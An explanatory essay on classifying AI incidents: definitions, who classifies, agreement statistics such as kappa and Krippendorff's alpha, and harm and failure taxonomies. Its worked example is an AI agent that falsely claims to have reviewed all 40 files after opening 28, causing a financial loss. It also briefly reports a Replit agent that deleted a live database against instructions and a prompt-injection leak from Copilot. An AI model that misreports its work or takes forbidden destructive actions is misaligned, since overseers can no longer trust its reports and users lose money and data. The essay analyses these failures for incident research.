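# Who should classify AI failures: the system itself, another model, or human analysts

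## What is being classified, and the three possible classifiers

AI incident classification means deciding what kind of event has occurred when an AI system fails or contributes to harm. Companies classify incidents to find out what to repair, and operators of public databases do it so that researchers can compare incidents. Under laws passed by the European Union, California and New York, some developers must also do it to determine whether they have to report an incident to a government. The label can come from the system that failed, from another AI model that reads about the failure, or from people.

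In an invented case, a company asks an AI agent (a language model that uses tools, such as a file reader, to carry out multi-step tasks on its own) to review 40 files of source code before a software release. The agent opens 28 of them, but in its final message it says it reviewed all 40 and found nothing serious. One of the 12 unopened files contains a defect in the payment code. The company releases the software, and two months later its accountants notice that it has been paying some suppliers twice. It recovers only part of the money.

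This incident could accurately be classified as a financial loss, incomplete work, a false statement by an AI system, or a programming mistake that a person made long before the agent was involved.

### Five judgements in one label

Classifying a case involves five judgements: whether it is an AI incident at all, what happened, what caused it, how severe the harm was, and whether anyone must report it. Each judgement needs its own evidence, and a classifier that has the evidence for one may have none for another.

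What happened is the easiest thing to establish here. The transcript, which records the agent's messages, tool calls and tool results, contains 28 successful file reads and a closing message that claims 40. Seeing the mismatch requires no knowledge of the suppliers. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that developers keep such logs for every component of an agent, not just the model. Those logs would matter in this case. If the agent had requested all 40 files and faulty code between the model and the file reader had dropped twelve of the requests without an error message, the closing claim would still be false, but the failure would be of a different kind.

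The cause of a failure is much harder to classify. Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of agent incidents into system factors (training, standing instructions, the surrounding code), contextual factors (the task, the tools, the information supplied) and cognitive errors. By cognitive errors they mean visible flaws in observing, understanding, deciding or acting, without claiming that the agent has a human-like mind. The agent may have overlooked twelve names at the bottom of a long file listing, an error of observation. It may have been close to its computing limit and stopped early. Or its training may have favoured reports that sound finished. Any of these could leave the same 28 file reads and the same false sentence. Telling them apart requires the agent's written reasoning, the tool's error records and the developer's notes on how it trained the model. Even the written reasoning is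 imperfect evidence, because Ezell and colleagues point out that it does not always match the process that produced the answer.

Part of the causal question may be unanswerable, such as whether the agent would have noticed the defect if it had opened the faulty file. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) drew on seven years of cataloguing AI incidents in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*. They observe that a causal claim about an AI system is a claim about what would have happened without its behaviour, and that it can be impossible to know whether such a claim is true.

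The evidence for severity is elsewhere, in bank statements and letters to suppliers, and it arrives late. On the day of the release, the loss was zero. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, suggest that a first report might leave some fields optional for this reason, including how many users an incident harmed and whether the damage is reversible.

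To decide whether an event is an AI incident, a classifier needs a definition and enough facts to apply it. The AI Incident Database, a public archive that human editors maintain, uses five questions from *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026): whether there is a specific event, whether an AI system is identifiable, whether that system helped to cause the harm, whether there was harm or a credible near harm, and whether the evidence is adequate. For the causal question, Atherton and McGregor ask whether the harm would probably have occurred in much the same way without the system. If the company would have released the software on schedule whatever the review found, the agent does not count as a cause under this test, and a classifier can learn this only by asking how the company makes its release decisions.

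Whether anyone must report the event depends on the wording of a particular law, who built the system, who used it, and where they did so. Someone can get the other four judgements right and still get this one wrong.

### Incidents, near misses and failures

A failure and an incident can each occur without the other. A system fails when it does not do what its task required. A chatbot that invents a court ruling in a draft nobody files has failed, but under Atherton and McGregor's rules this is not an incident, because nobody used the result. A voice-cloning program that helps a swindler impersonate someone may work exactly as its makers intended, but the fraud is still an incident. In the file review, the agent failed on the day it skipped the files, and the harm came weeks later.

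A near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not, falls between the two. The main definitions differ on where to put it.

The AI Incident Database counts an "alleged harm or near harm event" as an incident. "Alleged" means that an entry records what public sources claim, and the editors do not rule on fault. An event is near harm only if something outside the system prevented the damage. It is near harm if a robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, because the safeguard worked. The database calls a danger that has not yet led to any such event an "issue".

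The OECD, an intergovernmental body whose definitions many others borrow, counts an event as an AI incident only if harm occurred. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an incident as an event or series of events in which an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. Events that "could plausibly lead to" such harm, including near misses, are hazards. Financial harm counts as harm to property, so the double payments qualify as an incident.

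The third definition comes from AIAAIC, a repository of incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms and automation. As quoted by Sidhu and colleagues, it defines an incident as a sudden event, such as a loss or disruption, that has become publicly known and "causes or potentially causes harm". *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) omits the clause about harm, so the treatment of unrealised harm may be a later addition.

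Applied to four versions of the file review, the definitions come out roughly like this:

| Version of the case | AI Incident Database | OECD | AIAAIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company loses money | Incident | Incident | Incident, if it becomes public |
| An engineer happens on the defect the night before release | Incident (near harm) | Hazard | Arguable, and only if public |
| The agent's own software counts the opened files and blocks the false report | Usually not an incident | Hazard at most | Doubtful |
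| The agent skips the files in a test and nobody uses its report | Not an incident | Hazard at most | Doubtful |

Real cases divide in the same way. In June 2025 researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak confidential data. Ezell and colleagues analyse this as the "EchoLeak incident". *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of events involving AI agents, records the same discovery as a demonstrated capability, because nobody documented harm to a customer. It contrasts this with a case of actual harm reported the following month, in which a coding agent on the Replit platform deleted a live database despite repeated instructions to change nothing.

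Aligning the two vocabularies would not resolve the disagreement over near misses, because the AI Incident Database would still count them as incidents and the OECD would still count them as hazards. Paeth and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the database would bring its "issues" into line with the OECD's "hazards", but the October 2026 guide still uses "issues". Older industries have mostly decided that near misses are worth studying. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) cites the international aviation rules, which require investigation of near misses without assigning blame, and the Basel II banking rules, which treat near-miss data as an input to risk management.

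### One incident or many

Suppose the agent has the same habit everywhere. It has skipped files in 300 reviews for 50 customers, and nine of those customers have each lost money once. An engineer looking for the fault would count one problem, while an insurer would count nine. Anyone measuring how often the agent skips files needs both the 300 and the total number of reviews.

The AI Incident Database would start from the nine losses, provided that public sources documented them. Its editors attach later articles, lawsuits and official inquiries to the original event, so these don't raise the count. A separate event that involves the same system and much the same causes and harm is a "variant" of the known incident, although editors may open a new record if grouping the events would hide differences in who was involved or where they happened. The OECD's phrase "series of events" allows the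 losses to be considered together. Perset and Aranda explain that they chose it partly because small incidents can accumulate into a serious one, which someone who judged the nine losses one at a time might miss.

Some events have no clear edges. Paeth and colleagues discuss the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, in part because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the algorithm entered the process, or when the harm ended, given that many children went into foster care. The scandal could be counted as one incident or as a separate incident for each family. Sidhu and colleagues still list the general question of how to divide such events into incidents as an open problem.

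The choice of unit can outweigh everything else in the statistics. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, searched the AI Incident Database for cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025, a sixfold rise. But a few of the 2025 entries described whole populations of users, one of them based on OpenAI's own statement about its users. The estimated number of harms behind the twelve entries was between 10,014 and 110,025, compared with two in 2024. Neither the rise in entries nor the rise in estimated harms is a good measure of how much more dangerous chatbots became. Kumar and colleagues address this problem by stating their unit. They merged 602 candidate reports into 487 records, counted each campaign as one record however many pieces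 it had, and warn that their percentages therefore describe records, not victims.

Before anyone assigns a category, someone has to group the records that describe the same event, and this grouping is itself classification. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, uses a language model for this step. The model is instructed to keep records apart when unsure, because a wrong match erases an incident, while a missed match leaves a duplicate. Two further runs then check each matched pair without access to the first verdict, and the majority decides.

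Counting also depends on cause, which is often unknown. An editor has to know that the same fault caused two car crashes before calling them variants of each other. Paeth and colleagues note that reports of crashes involving the same vehicle model often lack the technical detail needed to distinguish a car that braked for no reason from one that misread a stop sign.

### What each classifier has to go on

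**The system itself** has its instructions, the contents of the files it opened, the results its tools returned and its working notes. It also has its internal state, the numerical activity that produces each word of the report, but it may not be able to describe that state accurately. It has no information about what happens after its last message. The suppliers receive their second payment weeks after the run ends, and a new copy of the model has no memory of the run unless someone supplies the transcript. The agent could therefore have reported that it read only 28 of the 40 files, but not how much money that would cost.

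That sentence would have taken almost no effort to write, and it would have come before the release, when it could still prevent the loss. No other classifier can label a failure as early or with as little effort. But training can give the agent something like a stake in the label, even though it has no salary or reputation to protect. Ezell and colleagues warn that users may give good ratings to answers that are agreeable rather than correct, which encourages more such answers, and "all 40 files reviewed" is the more agreeable answer here.

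**Another model.** A model classifier can use only the evidence it is given. It can count the file reads if it has the transcript, but not if it has only a news story about a company that paid its suppliers twice after an AI review. Public databases rely largely on news stories, and Ezell and colleagues found that the public notices in the Copilot case described the attack but left out the details that would explain why the assistant complied. Transcripts also get deleted. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default. In the file review, the accountants noticed the loss after two months, so the best evidence might already be gone unless the company had saved its own copy.

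A separate model is attractive because it can read thousands of transcripts in the time a person needs for a handful. Sidhu and colleagues describe developers who already monitor in layers, with fast filters while the system is in use, slower classifiers for whatever the filters flag, and periodic reviews of stored logs. People must then sort through the alerts. A separate model did not do the work under review, so it has no failure of its own to excuse. But the developer of the product under review often chooses the model, writes its instructions and sets its alarm threshold.

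**Human analysts** can read the same transcript, but they can also open the twelve files, telephone a supplier, ask the release manager what she would have done with an honest report, or run the agent again. They also notice problems that no monitor is set up to detect. In one analysis of failures in commercial AI cloud services, which Sidhu and colleagues cite, people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents.

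But human analysts have access to different evidence depending on their jobs. The developer's engineers have the training records, and the customer has the ledger. A database editor mostly has newspapers and court filings. Paeth and colleagues point out that even the developer may be missing something essential, because customers modify the systems they buy and logs can be incomplete, corrupted or deliberately destroyed. Human analysis is also slow. Reconstructing the file review, with interviews, might take days, which is too long to spend on each of 300 reviews.

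People also have the most to gain or lose from the label. The developer would prefer "customer failed to check the output", and the customer would prefer "defective product". The programmer who wrote the faulty payment code has reasons to call it an AI failure. Ezell and colleagues say that developers have little incentive to share some of what they find. Atherton and McGregor advise editors that an institution's own documents can be authoritative about what it did but self-protective about who was responsible. Editors have less at stake in any single case, but they have biases too, and Atherton and McGregor also warn them against overrepresenting events that are well publicised, easy to search for and reported in English.

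## How to measure whether classifiers agree

The usual way to test a classifier, whether a person or a model, is to give the same incidents to a second one and compare the labels. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, call what this tests reliability. It doesn't establish validity, which is whether the labels are true, because two coders can agree perfectly and both be wrong. If they keep contradicting each other, either someone is wrong or the categories don't fit the cases.

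### Percentage agreement and Cohen's kappa

Percentage agreement is the number of cases on which two coders chose the same label, divided by the number of cases. Suppose two coders each read 100 incident reports and mark every one "severe" or "not severe":

| | Coder B: severe | Coder B: not severe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: severe | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| Coder A: not severe | 7 | 75 | 82 |
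| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

They agree on 10 + 75 reports, or 85%. Some of that agreement would have arisen even if neither had read anything. Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960 for two coders and unordered categories, corrects for this:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the observed agreement, here 0.85. Pe is the agreement expected if each coder assigned labels at random, but at their own usual rate. Coder A says "severe" 18% of the time and coder B 17%, so by chance both would say it on 0.18 × 0.17 = 3.1% of reports. Both would say "not severe" on 0.82 × 0.83 = 68.1%. Pe is therefore about 0.71. Kappa is (0.85 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71), or about 0.48, which means the coders achieved roughly half of the possible agreement beyond chance.

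Without the correction, agreement percentages from different studies are not comparable. Two people guessing at random agree half the time when there are two equally likely labels, and a third of the time when there are three. Chance agreement is even higher when most cases belong to one category. If 95% of cases do, Artstein and Poesio calculate, chance alone produces 90.5% agreement, so coders who reach 90% have done worse than chance. In the example above, a coder who marked all 100 reports "not severe" without opening them would agree with coder A on 82, but kappa for that pair would be 0.

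### Why rare categories lower kappa

Now suppose the coders disagree on the same 15 reports, but both say "severe" on 42 and both say "not severe" on 43. Agreement is still 85%, but chance agreement falls to 0.50 because each coder uses the two labels about equally often. Kappa rises to 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.70.

Kappa can be higher on the balanced sample even if the coders are no better. If each coder correctly labels about 92% of severe incidents and 92% of the others, and they make mistakes independently, they will agree on about 85 reports in 100 whatever the mix. Their labels will look much like the balanced sample if half the incidents are severe, and like the table above if only 11 in 100 are. Kappa is lower when severe incidents are rare because a "severe" label is then more likely to be wrong. With 11 severe incidents, a coder catches about ten but also wrongly labels about seven of the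 89 milder ones as severe, so about four in ten of that coder's "severe" labels are mistakes. With 50 severe incidents, fewer than one in ten are.

Calculating agreement separately for each category makes this visible. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) calculates it as twice the number of cases on which both coders used the label, divided by the total number of times the two used it. For "severe" in the table, that is 20 / 35, or 57%, against 91% for "not severe". In the balanced sample, both figures are 85%. The paper's data came from two vets who judged whether the left eyes of 60 dogs were healthy enough for breeding. The vets agreed on 53 eyes (88%), but only one of those was a fail. Kappa was 0.18, and agreement on fails was 22%. When the researchers rebalanced the data but kept the seven disagreements,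 kappa rose to 0.77.

*Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* sets out an objection to how heavily kappa penalises agreement on a common category. Coders who put most cases in that category may have correctly recognised that most cases belong there, and kappa gives them no credit for it. Real coders also don't guess at random. Gwet's AC1, an alternative to kappa, estimates chance agreement differently and depends less on how common each label is. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), annotators answered "yes" to one question in only 11.8% of cases. Their answers gave a kappa of 0.411 but an AC1 of 0.846.

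Kappa's harshness is mostly deserved for incident work. AC1 is about 0.79 for the two coders in the table and 0.78 for coder A and the lazy coder who never opens a report. Severe incidents are usually the reason for classifying at all, so a measure that gives these two pairs nearly the same score should not be used alone. Artstein and Poesio defend kappa on similar grounds. They argue that reliability means being able to tell categories apart, so when one category dominates, the test is whether coders agree on the rare one.

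The safest course is to publish the full table of counts, or at least raw agreement, kappa and the agreement on each category. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement next to the corrected scores because one answer often dominates in safety evaluations. Kappas should not be ranked across samples with different mixes of incidents. A team that picks plenty of severe incidents for its reliability test tends to get a higher kappa than a team that codes incidents as they arrive.

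### Ordered labels, larger teams and several labels per case

Plain kappa counts every disagreement equally. On a severity scale from 1 to 4, that makes a 1 against a 2 as bad as a 1 against a 4. Quadratic weighted kappa uses the squared distance between the two labels instead:

κw = 1 − Σ(i − j)²Oij / Σ(i − j)²Eij

Here Oij is the number of cases that one coder labelled i and the other labelled j, and Eij is the number expected by chance. A three-step disagreement counts nine times as much as a one-step disagreement.

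The choice between plain and weighted kappa can change the result a great deal. *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977) gives the diagnoses that two neurologists made from the records of 149 patients in Winnipeg, on a four-step scale from certain multiple sclerosis to doubtful or none. The neurologists chose the same step for 64 patients, or 43%, and plain kappa is 0.21. But 64 of the 85 disagreements were only one step apart, and quadratic weighted kappa is 0.52. The better statistic depends on which disagreements matter. If a company sends every failure rated level 3 or above to its lawyers, a disagreement between 2 and 3 matters far more than one between 3 and 4, and the useful test is plain kappa on the two groups "below 3" and "3 or above".

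Fleiss' kappa handles three or more coders. For each case it takes the share of coder pairs that agree:

Pi = Σ nij(nij − 1) / (N(N − 1))

N is the number of coders, and nij is the number who gave case i label j. If two coders out of three say "severe", one pair out of three agrees, and the case scores 0.33. Po is the average score over all cases. Pe is the sum of the squares of each label's share of all the labels given, and the rest of the calculation is the same as for Cohen's kappa. With two coders, Fleiss' kappa can differ slightly from Cohen's because it pools their labels, while Cohen's uses each coder's own rates. James (2026) notes in *Counting on Consensus* that Fleiss' kappa also needs the same number of labels for every case.

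Incident teams often can't meet that condition, because people join late or skip reports. Krippendorff's alpha allows for missing labels as well as for any number of coders:

α = 1 − Do / De

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − Do/De, where Do is the average observed disagreement and De is the disagreement expected by chance. Both depend on how the person running the test chooses to measure the distance between two labels. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives an example with four coders and 12 cases, in which seven of the 48 possible labels are missing. Alpha is 0.743 if the five labels are treated as names, 0.815 if they are treated as ranks and 0.849 if they are treated as evenly spaced numbers, so an alpha reported without its distance measure is hard to interpret.

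Some incidents need several labels at once. The agent that claimed to have reviewed 40 files caused a financial loss, left its work incomplete and made a false statement. The Jaccard index compares two coders' sets of labels by dividing the number of labels they share by the number that either of them used:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If one coder chooses those three labels and the other chooses financial loss, incomplete work and programming mistake, they share two of four labels, and J is 0.5. Averaging J over all cases gives a score for the pair, but the score isn't corrected for chance, so a label that both coders attach to nearly everything will inflate it. One remedy is to use 1 − J as the distance in Krippendorff's alpha. Artstein and Poesio warn that several ways of measuring the distance between sets are defensible, and that each produces a different alpha from the same labels. *Measuring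 agreement among several raters classifying subjects* instead extends Fleiss' kappa to multiple labels, and advises checking the score for each category, since a high overall score can hide poor agreement on one category.

### Agreement is not accuracy

All these measures assume that the coders worked independently. If they talk before they label, they may agree because one persuaded the other, so the measurement has to come before any discussion. Coders who never meet can still make the same mistake. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) examined 91 conversations in which most of the human annotators disagreed with most of a panel of three models about a user's intent. One recurring human mistake was to choose only one category when several applied, such as "financial harm" without "non-violent crime". Majority voting did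 not correct this because most of the annotators had made the same mistake.

Models share errors too. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), 14 language models checked whether labels were valid. All 14 missed the same 26% of the invalid labels, and only 2% were caught by every model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. One Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated link between them, gave the same wrong answer in more than 99% of those cases. The more accurate two models were, the more their errors tended to coincide. Agreement from a second accurate model is therefore weaker confirmation than it looks, even when that model comes from another company.

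Running one model several times is an even weaker test. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) asked models which of two answers was better, then repeated the question and also swapped the order of the answers. Although Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 3.1 Pro had almost the same repeat reliability on one benchmark (0.979 and 0.978), swapping the order changed Qwen's verdict on 37% of items and Gemini's on 2%. Developers can also raise repeat reliability without improving the judgement, by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. In an essay-scoring test, *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that temperature accounted for between 38% and 100% of the variation across repeated scores. It also found that averaging many runs didn't help with models that were consistently too strict or too lenient.

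A consensus label, which human coders settle on after discussing their differences, is not ground truth either. Discussion can catch a misread date or a skipped paragraph, but it can't produce a single right answer where the instructions allow two. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) gives examples of this for toxic language, threats to physical safety and even factual accuracy. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) re-examined three benchmarks and found that, on every criterion, human raters reached only partial or low consensus on more than a third of the items.

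Pooled labels can also make a model look better than it is. Individual quirks partly cancel out in the pool, so agreeing with it may be easier than agreeing with any one person. It is then unfair to compare a model's agreement with the pool to the agreement between two individuals. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* uses a better comparison. It sets one human rater aside, measures how well that person agrees with the median of the others, and holds the model to that standard.

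### Labels that a record can settle

An analyst can check the transcript to see whether an agent opened a file, but has to judge whether the resulting loss was severe. The transcript of the file review contains 28 successful reads, so two coders who both record 40 agree perfectly and are both wrong. For labels that can be checked this way, the right measure is accuracy against the record, meaning how many of the skipped files a classifier finds and how many of the files it reports as skipped were actually skipped. Measuring agreement between coders takes little work, but for these labels it serves only as an early warning of errors.

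Coders can't read labels such as "severe" or "intended to deceive" directly from a log. The transcript contains the false sentence, and perhaps some written reasoning before it, but a coder still has to infer the intent. For such labels, agreement among independent coders who follow the same written definitions is often the best evidence available, though it is evidence about the definitions as much as about the incident. Teams can replace part of a judgement with a fact they can check in records, such as whether a loss exceeded €10,000. Someone still has to judge whether €10,000 is a severe loss, but they do so once, in writing, instead of each coder deciding privately on every case.

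Classifiers can check labels poorly even when the labels are checkable. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) compared two small models' scores with human ratings. In mathematics, where answers can usually be verified, the correlation with human ratings was 0.51 for one model and 0.03 for the other. Both correlations were below 0.16 in writing, where answers mostly can't be verified.

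### How many cases are enough

MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study of 10 incidents. With a sample that small, one changed label moves exact agreement by 0.10. If two coders agree on eight of the ten incidents, their long-run rate of agreement could plausibly be from about 44% to 97%. Chance-corrected scores are even more sensitive to a single label. In another of Krippendorff's examples, two coders agree on six of ten items, and alpha is 0.095. If one coder had labeled the first item differently, they would have agreed on seven items, and alpha would have been 0.37.

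A hundred cases are enough for a rough estimate of agreement if the labels are fairly balanced, but not if one label is rare. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) used 100 texts per study. In four studies where fewer than 14% of the labels were positive, raw agreement was above 85% but alpha was below 0.45. Changing a single label can shift such an alpha dramatically, according to the paper. *Comparison of the Null Distributions of Weighted Kappa and the C Ordinal Statistic* (Cicchetti and Fleiss) puts the minimum for weighted kappa to work properly at between 20 and 100 cases, depending on the length of the scale. A precise estimate can take many more.

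More labels on the same incident do not substitute for more incidents. Kowalska and colleagues explain that a vet who has seen one of a dog's eyes already knows something about the other, so counting both as separate cases makes the result look more precise than it is. Counting ten harm ratings of one badly written incident report as ten separate cases creates the same problem.

### "Fair", "moderate" and "substantial"

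Many papers describe kappa values in words. The most common scale comes from Landis and Koch, who called values up to 0.20 slight, 0.21 to 0.40 fair, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial, and higher values almost perfect. They introduced these bands to discuss their multiple sclerosis example and described the divisions as "clearly arbitrary". The vets' kappa of 0.18 is "slight" on this scale but "poor" on two others that Kowalska and colleagues cite. Artstein and Poesio describe deciding what level of agreement is adequate as "little more than a black art". They report that Krippendorff, whose standard is much stricter, came to regard 0.80 as the minimum for any serious purpose.

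The two coders with the 100 incident reports score 0.48, which is "moderate" on the Landis and Koch scale and far below what Krippendorff accepts. With only 100 reports, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.25 to 0.7, so the agreement could be anywhere from "fair" to "substantial". How the company will use the "severe" label matters more. If it uses the label only to choose which reports an engineer reads first, it can send her all 25 that either coder marked, and she reads at most 15 unnecessarily. If it uses the label to choose which customers to warn, it needs to settle those 15 disagreements one by one.

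## Human analysts: taxonomies, coding procedure and agreement

People who classify AI incidents usually work from a taxonomy, a fixed set of defined categories. Sidhu and colleagues divide the main taxonomies for incident databases into those that describe the harm an incident caused and those that describe why it happened. Engineers who study AI agents also use taxonomies of what went wrong in the transcript. Coders agree much more on some of these questions than on others, partly because the evidence for each differs so much.

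### Taxonomies of harm, cause and behaviour

One of the two most prominent taxonomies in the AI Incident Database, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), deals with harm. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) sets four conditions for an AI harm: an entity that suffered the harm, a harm that occurred or could have occurred, an AI system, and a direct link between the system's behaviour and the harm. The link exists only if the harm would not have happened without that behaviour. The 2018 death of a pedestrian hit by a self-driving Uber car in Arizona qualifies, because the car's model was slow to recognise that a pedestrian was there. A driverless train's collision with a wall in Delhi in 2017 does not qualify, because staff had failed to apply the brakes after a maintenance check.

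CSET's coders then decide whether the harm was tangible (injury, financial loss or physical damage) or intangible. They track three intangible harms: detrimental content such as misinformation, unequal treatment based on a protected characteristic, and violations of rights or democratic norms. Many incidents in the database do not meet CSET's definition of AI harm. In the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts*, 59 of the 82 coded incidents in the information and communication sector meet it.

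MIT's domain taxonomy also sorts incidents by harm, into seven domains and 24 subdomains. A separate MIT causal taxonomy sorts them by whether a human, an AI or something else was responsible, whether the act was intentional, and whether it came before or after deployment. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) criticises these categories as too broad because they do not distinguish a mistake by the developer from one by the organisation that adopted the system.

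The Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy (GMF) goes further into technical causes. Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, ask coders to record what the system was for (such as "Translation"), how its makers built it (such as "Transformer Neural Network") and what technical fault led to the harm (such as "Distributional Bias"). Coders mark each label "known" if they are nearly certain of it, or "potential" if their confidence is only above average. They must also attach the passages that support the label and explain their reasoning. GMF does not suit every incident because, as Paeth and colleagues point out, a malicious deepfake can do harm without any technical fault.

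Cemri and colleagues published the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) in 2025 for transcripts of AI agents that work in teams. It has 14 failure modes in three groups, which *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) summarises as flaws in system design, breakdowns in coordination between agents, and missing or incorrect checks of the results. The modes describe visible behaviour. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) defines "step repetition" as repeating earlier steps without making progress, and "premature termination" as stopping before the task is complete. Coders need the transcript to apply these labels, so they can rarely use them on a news report.

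The agent that opened 28 of 40 files could receive these labels:

| Taxonomy | A reasonable label | What a second coder might choose |
|---|---|---|
| CSET | Tangible harm that occurred: financial loss | No AI harm, because the company would have released the software anyway |
| GMF | Goal: code review (known). Method: language model (known). Failure cause: training that favoured finished-sounding reports (potential) | Failure cause: software that dropped the file requests (potential) |
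| MIT causal taxonomy | AI, unintentional, after deployment | Human, because a programmer wrote the defect |
| MAST | Premature termination | Disobeying the task specification, or incomplete verification |

The second coder's choices are all defensible. MAST is the most awkward fit, because at least three of its modes describe the case accurately. The agent stopped early, ignored an instruction to review every file, and didn't check its closing claim against its own file reads. If the agent's notes say it will read all 40 files, "reasoning-action mismatch" applies as well. Yet none of the 14 modes is simply a false report of completed work, the failure that misled the company.

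CSET's autonomy field causes a similar problem. Level 1 is for systems that operate without simultaneous human oversight, and level 3 is for systems that give information to a person who then decides. The agent read the files unsupervised, but a release manager acted on its report, so one careful coder could choose level 1 and another level 3.

### The coding procedure

Coding starts with the codebook, the written rules for applying each label. CSET's team spent a year coding about 100 incidents while it worked out its definitions. Hoffmann and Frase recommend that others work the same way, by trying the categories on representative incidents, looking at the results, refining the definitions, adding guidance and repeating.

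Much of the resulting codebook consists of rules for small decisions, which are listed on the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* page. Coders count every injury regardless of severity, so a lost limb and a scraped elbow each count as one. They estimate a missing year if the sources give some basis for it, but leave a missing day blank. They record discrimination only when there is clear evidence of it, not because they expect it from that kind of system.

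The codebook also divides the main judgement into steps. A coder first records whether any loss, damage or injury occurred, ignoring whether AI was involved. The coder then answers separate questions about whether there was an AI system, whether its behaviour can be linked to the harm, and whether there is an identifiable victim. The coder assigns an overall level of harm last. If two coders assign different levels, they can find the step where they disagreed. In the file review, they would probably agree on the loss and the victim but disagree about whether the system's behaviour can be linked to the harm.

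Even a careful codebook can contradict itself. One CSET question concerns tests by "developers, producers or researchers", but under the definition below it, coders should answer "yes" for tests by "developers, producers or journalists". A coder could classify a university team's experiment either way, depending on whether they follow the question or the definition.

Once the codebook is ready, at least two people should apply it without seeing each other's labels. Two CSET coders independently classified every incident. Colleagues then reviewed the labels, and the team checked a random selection before publication. Reviewers can catch a misread article or a broken coding rule. The random check gives some idea of how many errors remain if the checker starts from the original reports rather than only judging whether the labels look plausible.

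Teams also need a way to settle disagreements, called adjudication. The database's description of CSET's process includes no rule for this. In *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?*, two researchers coded 202 incidents from the AIAAIC repository. Each week they coded the same reports separately, then met to settle their differences and revise the codes. In *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026), three people independently labelled each of 536 failed agent runs. A fourth person then read the whole transcript and the three coders' notes before choosing the final labels, and could overrule the three even when they all agreed.

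Teams can still measure agreement afterwards if they keep the original labels. Luan and colleagues measured agreement this way, using only the three independent sets of labels. The method section of *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* gives no agreement score.

CSET's results have the same gap. The AI Incident Database has separate pages for individual coders' labels, including *CSETv1_Annotator-1* and *CSETv1_Annotator-3*, but neither page gives an agreement score, nor do Hoffmann and Frase. An outsider could try to calculate one for incidents that appear in both sets, but it might be too high because CSET's labels went through peer review before publication and coders may have changed some to match.

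### How often human coders agree

Published agreement scores range from poor to perfect. Among taxonomies of agent failures, MAST has the highest kappa, 0.88. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026) reports this figure for the expert coders who guided MAST's development. Cemri and colleagues built the taxonomy from 150 transcripts, but the kappa may be based on a different number.

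Two studies of other kinds of incident also found high agreement. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) sorted 156 breakdowns of services that run AI models into four causes: infrastructure, model configuration, the software that runs the model, and operations. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) covers failures in how companies measure their AI systems. Its author and an outside engineer sorted 20 incidents into six classes and agreed on all 20.

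Agreement was lower in the two larger studies of agent transcripts. Luan and colleagues reduced MAST to four categories. Coders could assign several to a run but had to choose one as primary. In *The Collaboration Tax*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave each of two agents half the information needed to solve a puzzle and studied why the pairs failed. Four experts read 100 conversations and answered four yes-or-no questions about each.

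| Study | Cases | Coders | What they judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAST | Taxonomy built from 150 transcripts | Expert coders | 14 failure modes | Kappa 0.88 |
| *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* | 31 | Two independent labels per case | Four causes of service failures | Cohen's kappa 0.89 |
| *Evaluation Blindness* | 20 | 2 | Six classes of measurement failure | 20 out of 20 |
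| Luan and colleagues | 536 | 3 | Primary category | Fleiss' kappa 0.622 |
| | | | Exact set of categories | 0.574 |
| | | | Repeated or stalled progress: present or not | 0.374 |
| Sun and colleagues | 100 | 4 | Did the agents combine their information? | Fleiss' kappa 0.694 |
| | | | Did they ask each other for facts? | 0.650 |
| | | | Did the partner recheck the answer? | 0.567 |
| | | | Did every claim have a source? | 0.398 |

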